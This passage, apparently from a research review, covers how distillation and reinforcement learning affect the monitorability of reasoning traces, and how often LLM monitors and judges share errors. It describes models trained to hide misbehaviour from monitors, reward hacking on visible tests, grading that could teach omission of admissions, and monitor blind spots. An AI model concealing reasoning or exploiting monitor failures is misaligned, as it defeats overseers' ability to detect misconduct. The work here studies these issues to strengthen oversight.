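Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students with the same base as their teacher when they used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. But the probabilities included those of animal names, even though the text contained none. Removing these tokens from the loss sharply reduced transfer in the cases tested, so much of the signal was visible to anyone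 with access to the probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. Many experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. Tang and colleagues then produced it while training all the weights of the small Pythia model. Their result shows that LoRA is not necessary, but not how strong the effect would be in a large model when all the weights are trained.

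A company that buys text from a closed model and trains a model with a different base on it is unlikely to pick up much of a trait that the text doesn't express. The risk is greater when a developer continues training another company's open model, or trains a new version on traces from an earlier model with the same base. Two models from one family don't necessarily share a base, because models of different sizes can't have the same initial weights. Open-weight teachers also supply the token probabilities needed for on-policy distillation.

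A different base model does not protect a student model from traits that the text expresses. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text, which can carry more meaning than number sequences. Reasoning traces are also natural language, and a student that imitates them can learn to rationalise or to submit an answer straight after checking an example.

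Masking part of the training data might help prevent a student model from inheriting its teacher's blind spots. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work showing that subliminal transfer mostly disappears when training excludes a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Finding these tokens requires comparing teachers, which is difficult if a developer doesn't know which trait to look for or can't run the teacher.

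### Graders that saw the reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly shown reasoning traces to the language models that scored responses during some reinforcement learning. If a grader gave lower scores to traces that admitted cheating, the model being trained could have learned to leave out the admission.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, saw an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI staff. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of training trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

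OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that Instant's monitorability score was unaffected. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured in the traces didn't change.

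Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those, the penalty would apply to just 15 trajectories in a million (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same.

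Redwood estimated about a 3 percent chance that the training had suppressed statements of this kind. Even if it had, Redwood thought the traces would probably reveal an attempted harmful action. The greater harm would be losing evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place. OpenAI's tests are good evidence against a large, general decline in monitorability, but much weaker evidence against the omission of one rare kind of statement.

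Anthropic has reported similar errors. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the largest error exposed reasoning to the reward process in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doesn't think these accidents are the main cause of the difference. A model that sometimes reasons in its visible answer may also learn to make its hidden reasoning look like an answer.

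Later models could inherit any damage. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on older models' outputs, and says this could pass on traces that are hard to monitor. It raises the same concern about using Anthropic's affected models to start the reasoning training of their successors. Pachocki and colleagues found that model-generated data can increase control over traces, which makes this inheritance plausible, but greater control doesn't show that a model has inherited a particular omission.

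The accidents show how a teacher model might acquire a blind spot, but they don't measure its spread, so it is an inference that other laboratories' students would inherit it. Claude and GPT models are among the alleged teachers of several Chinese models, but a student could copy the omission only if it learned from the affected models and received enough of their reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

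Most developers train a student further after distillation, and reinforcement learning at this stage can make its traces easier or harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and on Qwen3-4B. They trained copies of each model on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or combinations of these, rewarding only accuracy and format.

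A Qwen2.5 model then monitored the traces, mostly for the influence of planted hints. The table shows the highest average g-mean² score reached under four training plans. "Mixed tasks" means mathematics, code and science.

| Training data | R1's 1.5B student | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.420 | 0.542 |
| Mixed tasks and instruction following together | 0.500 | 0.633 |
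| Mixed tasks, then instruction following | 0.566 | 0.639 |

The same R1 student could therefore end up with very different levels of monitorability. Instruction-following data helped most when combined with other tasks. It may help because the model has to track explicit requirements, though this explanation is tentative. Most gains came in the first 300 steps, and training on mathematics alone then caused a slight decline. Better task performance didn't reliably make traces easier to monitor.

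The comparison somewhat favours the last plan, which used 1,200 training steps instead of 800. Taking the best score from each run also favours runs with lucky fluctuations. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, and didn't find that answers depended more strongly on the reasoning. So a student might report a hint more often without relying any more on the steps it writes.

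### Training for monitorability

Two methods published in October 2026 make monitorability an explicit goal. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces that carry information about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model writes output $i$ after its own trace, $\bar p_i$ is the average probability of that output across all the traces for the prompt, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the probability is 0.8 after the output's own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, and the natural logarithm of $0.8/0.25$ is about 1.16. If all four traces made the output equally likely, the reward would be zero. In the date task, a trace that contains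 the fixed numbers should make that program much more likely than a trace that describes a general solution.

A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code between its traces and outputs. The method discourages this by penalising changes in how the model turns a given trace into an output. It also concentrates on the least informative traces. It uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn what would fool a particular one.

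Anwar and colleagues applied the method to two models that had learned to conceal misbehaviour. One was a Qwen2.5 coding model that had been trained against a monitor and wrote programs that passed only the visible tests. The other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and hide its reasoning from a monitor. The last row multiplies the misbehaviour rate by the share that the monitor missed.

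| | Coder before | Coder after | Support model before | Support model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of misbehaviour detected | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undetected misbehaviour | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

Both models misbehaved less, and the monitor caught more of what remained. Longer traces don't explain the coder's improvement, because a version rewarded for length wrote traces of about the same length but had a detection rate of only 3.9 percent. Even after the repair, the monitor missed most of the coder's cheating.

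A third test applied a repair method to a model that had learned to keep its reasoning short. The method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on GPQA science questions while preserving 80 percent of the reduction in length. It recovered only 42 percent on MMLU-Pro and 24 percent on AIME, so repair on one kind of task didn't fully transfer to others.

The method also helped R1's 7B Qwen student, whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. A monitor read partial traces from the student on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether each response would be safe. The method raised the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, from 63.8 to 74.6 percent. This shows that a teacher doesn't fully determine its student's monitorability. It doesn't show that the method removes an inherited omission, because the experiment didn't identify one.

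Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, instead train models to explain how something in the prompt affected them. They built pairs of tasks with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer, relevant evidence or an incentive to deceive, and compared three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model receives extra guidance and writes traces that explain the influence. The student learns from these traces without seeing the guidance.
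- In reinforcement learning, one judge checks the output and another checks whether the trace attributes it to the influence. The model gains 4 points if both say yes, loses 2 if they disagree, and receives nothing if both say no.
- In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own traces, and the frozen copy uses the guidance to score each token.

Fu and colleagues also add a lower bound to OpenAI's intervention score, which can overstate detection. In the earlier example of a professor's hint, the monitor flagged 60 percent of the hinted answers, and the hint caused at least 70.6 percent of them. The original formula gives a detection rate of 85 percent, while the lower bound is $(0.60+0.706-1)/0.706$, or about 43 percent. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

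The experiments covered three models, three monitors and three methods, for 27 combinations in all. The average score improved in all 27 under the original measure and in 26 under the stricter one. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points. The largest came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small 3.2, whose score with gpt-oss-120b as the monitor rose from 45.8 to 76.3, and from 36.6 to 61.6 under the stricter measure.

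A Qwen model served as the judge during reinforcement learning, but the improvements also appeared with monitors from Meta and OpenAI, so the models had learned more than how to satisfy one judge. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether the models would still disclose influences when told to hide them, or whether monitors would catch more reward hacking. The reinforcement learning reward also gives a model 4 points for deceiving openly on deception tasks and nothing for staying honest, so the model could learn to deceive more often while becoming easier to monitor.

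The supervised method is a form of distillation in which the teacher is a version of the model that discloses more. It raised the original score by 2 to 19.5 points across the nine combinations of model and monitor. Students can therefore learn disclosure from a teacher's traces, at least when both start from the same model. If this also works across base models, a widely copied teacher that discloses well could make other labs' models easier to monitor.

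## Statistics on whether monitors make the same mistakes

Most monitors are language models, with a base model and often a teacher model. OwlSight, for example, is a fine-tuned Qwen model, as are many of the models whose reasoning it might have to check. A monitor that shares a generator's misconception may accept reasoning that a differently trained monitor would question. If two monitors share a misconception, the second is less likely to catch what the first misses. Researchers have measured shared mistakes in hundreds of models, mostly by comparing the models' answers on test questions.

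### How to measure shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure from 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies, and let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be

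$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Error consistency is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. The score is negative if they tend to fail on different questions.

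Two models that are each 90 percent accurate would match on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91 percent, $k$ is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. They then disagree on 9 percent of questions, so each is wrong alone on 4.5 percent and both are wrong on 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. A 9-point rise in agreement therefore makes shared errors more than five times as common. The extra 4.5 points of shared error correspond to the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

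Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores confidence. A model that gives an option a probability of 51 percent and one that gives it 49 percent may count as disagreeing, although they hardly differ. Their alternative, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), starts from the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own distribution:

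$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$. The agreement expected by chance is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\text{average of }\frac{1}{n-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and $n$ is the number of options in a question. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly. CAPA then combines the two quantities in the same way as error consistency.

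Suppose the two models in the example answer questions with four options and are always fully confident. Chance agreement is then about 81.3 percent. CAPA is 0.52 if they choose the same wrong option every time they are both wrong, and 0.32 if they do so only a third of the time, as expected from random choices among the three wrong options. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong value, so CAPA equals error consistency for a monitor that returns "Applied" or "Not Applied" without a probability.

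### Judges that resemble the models they grade

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' free-text answers to thousands of difficult questions without seeing reference answers. They used the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

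Part of that correlation reflects accuracy, since a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a significant correlation, from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

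Shared misconceptions are a plausible cause, because a judge with the same misconception as the model will mark a wrong answer right. The same could happen to a monitor that judges whether a step in a trace is sound, but it is less of a danger for one that only has to detect a written plan to cheat. The experiment is correlational. Proving the cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call a challenging open problem.

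### Capability, developer and architecture

In the same paper, the researchers sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA's correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting the result. This excludes cases where a company distilled its own models, but different companies may still have used the same teacher or pretrained on the same web pages. The trend could therefore come partly from these shared sources.

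*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

A regression then separated the effects of several characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points each added to a pair's rate of agreement on wrong answers. The last row combines three regression coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

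| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | not measured |
| Both more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Sharing a developer or an architecture made models' mistakes more alike, but on HELM, high accuracy increased the similarity far more than a shared developer did. Choosing a monitor from another company would therefore have removed only a small part of the overlap in mistakes. The regression has no term for a shared teacher model, so any effect of distillation is mixed into the estimates for the other terms.

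The public record of model ancestry can be incomplete. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An analysis that relied on company names would treat them as unrelated.

The researchers' measure would be useless for monitors that answer yes or no, because two such monitors always give the same verdict when both are wrong. The relevant statistic for them is how often both are wrong on the same case.

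### Newer models and larger panels

The models in these two studies are now at least a generation old, but later work has found that newer models still share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two models' errors were slightly more correlated, on average, when both came from the same developer's family. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

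Correlations between pairs of models can also fail to show when a whole group misses the same case. Suppose three monitors each miss two of four equally common cases, and any two monitors share exactly one missed case, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three might miss the same case, leaving a quarter of the misconduct undetected. Or each pair might share a different missed case, in which case every case is caught by at least one monitor.

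Chen tested a larger pool of 67 models and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail about 2 percent. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and an error in the answer key could make every model look wrong, but the result suggests that combining many monitors may help less than their pairwise correlations imply.

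Multiple-choice tests can make this problem look smaller, since a model may guess correctly. When Chen asked difficult science questions in free-response form, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7 percent of them. Monitors usually give yes-or-no verdicts, which are even easier to guess than multiple-choice answers, so a panel may appear to catch some cases that none of its members understood.

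Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time.

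Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on this task, but measures difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. An item that is easy for people can be hard for every language model, and that also counts as difficulty in the Eckhardt–Lee model. We therefore can't determine from this result whether the judges inherited their mistakes or found the same items hard for other reasons.

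Models can also make the same mistakes on questions that require specialist knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

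Few studies of this kind test monitors. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 open models used as monitors. It found that more skilled monitors agreed more because they detected the same real cases, and that mixing families of base models did not measurably improve detection.

### Reading internal states instead of answers

Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, a monitor that read their internal activity might avoid some of their shared mistakes. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters from five families.

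Pairs of models judged the same true and false claims. A false agreement occurred when both accepted a false claim, much as two monitors might both clear a trace that conceals cheating. The researchers compared the models' yes-or-no outputs with the predictions of linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They adjusted the outputs so that each model accepted claims as often as its probe did, because a method that accepts more claims will produce more false agreements.

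Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims because each probe accepted fewer false claims. Their errors were no more independent than those of the outputs, with an average correlation of 0.28 for the main type of probe and 0.25 for outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because only the probes were trained on labelled examples.

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the main type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But false agreement hardly changed, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with the main type and rising from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with the other.

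Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out reduced the drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.30 with the main type of probe. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few pairs remained.

### What a monitor from another family is worth

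The study's formula for false agreement also gives the rate at which two monitors both miss a case of misconduct:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the monitors' miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies the formula to several invented pairs, using the correlations from the main type of probe.

| Pair of monitors | Miss rates | Correlation | Both miss |
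|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different families | 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, both more accurate | 8% and 8% | 0.36 | 3.3% |
| Different families, one less accurate | 10% and 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

Two monitors from the same family that each miss 10 percent of misconduct cases would both miss about 42 of 1,000 cases. Replacing one with an equally good monitor from another family would reduce that number by about 9. Lowering both monitors' miss rates to 8 percent would have the same effect. If the monitor from the other family missed 15 percent of cases, the replacement would bring no benefit.

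These figures depend on the assumption that misses of misconduct are as correlated as errors about factual claims, which nobody has established. Averages also hide large differences, since false agreement in the study ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent depending on the pair of models and the dataset. A developer would do better to test particular pairs of monitors on its own labelled cases than to choose pairs by model family.

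Labelled cases are scarce in deployment, but some shared errors can be detected without them. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, whichever statement is true. With the adjusted outputs, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of false agreements, depending on the dataset.

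A developer could adapt the check by asking each of two monitors whether a program is general and whether it works only on the visible tests. But the check finds only contradictions, so it would miss the error if both monitors read Model B's trace in the date task and wrongly concluded that its program was general and not limited to the tests.

### Favouring a student or a relative

None of these correlations separates the effect of a teacher from that of a base model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer by training copies of the same base model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then having the teachers judge which of two students gave the better answer. Since the students started from the same weights, a teacher's preference for its own student has to come from the training data.

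The score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average rate for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60 percent of comparisons and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40 percent, the average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20 percent. The score is the mean of this figure for the two judges.

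GPT-4o and Gemini favoured their own students, with a score of 23.6 percent for students based on a Mistral model and 27.9 percent for students based on a Qwen model. Llama and Gemini did too, with scores of 16.4 and 21.9 percent. But the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so the effect depends on which two models are compared.

The bias was smaller when the judge was a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself. It averaged 8.9 percent for a judge from the same series of models and 2.8 percent for one from a different series in the same family. It was strongest on subjective questions. A monitor that learned from the same teacher as a generator might therefore rate the generator's vague excuses more favorably, but the experiment measured preferences between answers, not failures to detect misconduct.

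Some evidence also goes against a general family bias. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied tools that turn a model's internal activity into English explanations. For each conversation, a small Qwen model wrote a true account and up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A judge then read either the conversation or an explanation from one of these tools and tried to pick out the true account.

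If judges favoured text from their own model family, a Qwen judge might have scored differently from one from another family. The table shows the share of false accounts that each judge ranked below the true one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

| Judge | Reading the conversation | Reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, from the writer's family | 0.988 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.999 | 0.615 |

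The related model gained no advantage in either test, and neither did the writer model when it judged the explanations. Relative to a baseline that used explanations of unrelated conversations, the writer model achieved 11.2 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 12.0 percent for DeepSeek. When the true accounts were reworded, the figures were 7.9 and 12.5 percent.

However, the Qwen model wrote both the true and the false accounts, so a bias toward its style would have favored both. DeepSeek's model is also newer, which could hide a small family advantage. Denamganaï's control is good evidence that self-preference did not inflate the scores in that experiment, but it didn't test whether two related judges miss the same false claims.

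### The untested case

Most of these studies measure answers to test questions or judgements about short factual claims. Monitoring a reasoning trace is a different task, because the monitor has to detect what a generator intends, whether it acts on that intent and sometimes what it leaves out. Two monitors could have the same factual knowledge and still differ in how readily they flag an abrupt change of plan. Gorbett and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the six models where it was optional, so their results may not hold, even on factual claims, for monitors that reason before giving a verdict.

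Tests on traces rarely show whether monitors make the same mistakes. For example, monitors from several companies did badly on the reward hacking traces in the OwlSight tests, but their total scores don't show whether they missed the same traces. Publishing each monitor's verdict on each trace would let other researchers compute error consistency without running the monitors again.

Separating the effects of distillation and shared pretraining would require a new experiment. Researchers could create four monitors by training copies of two base models on traces from two teachers, one copy for each combination of base model and teacher. All four would receive the same monitoring instructions and read the same traces, with labels based on what the generators actually did. Some pairs of monitors would share only a base model, others only a teacher, and the rest neither. If misses overlapped more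 in the pairs that shared only a teacher than in those that shared neither, distillation would be the likely cause. The same monitors could also read traces from other students of each teacher, to test whether a monitor misses more when it has the same teacher as the generator.
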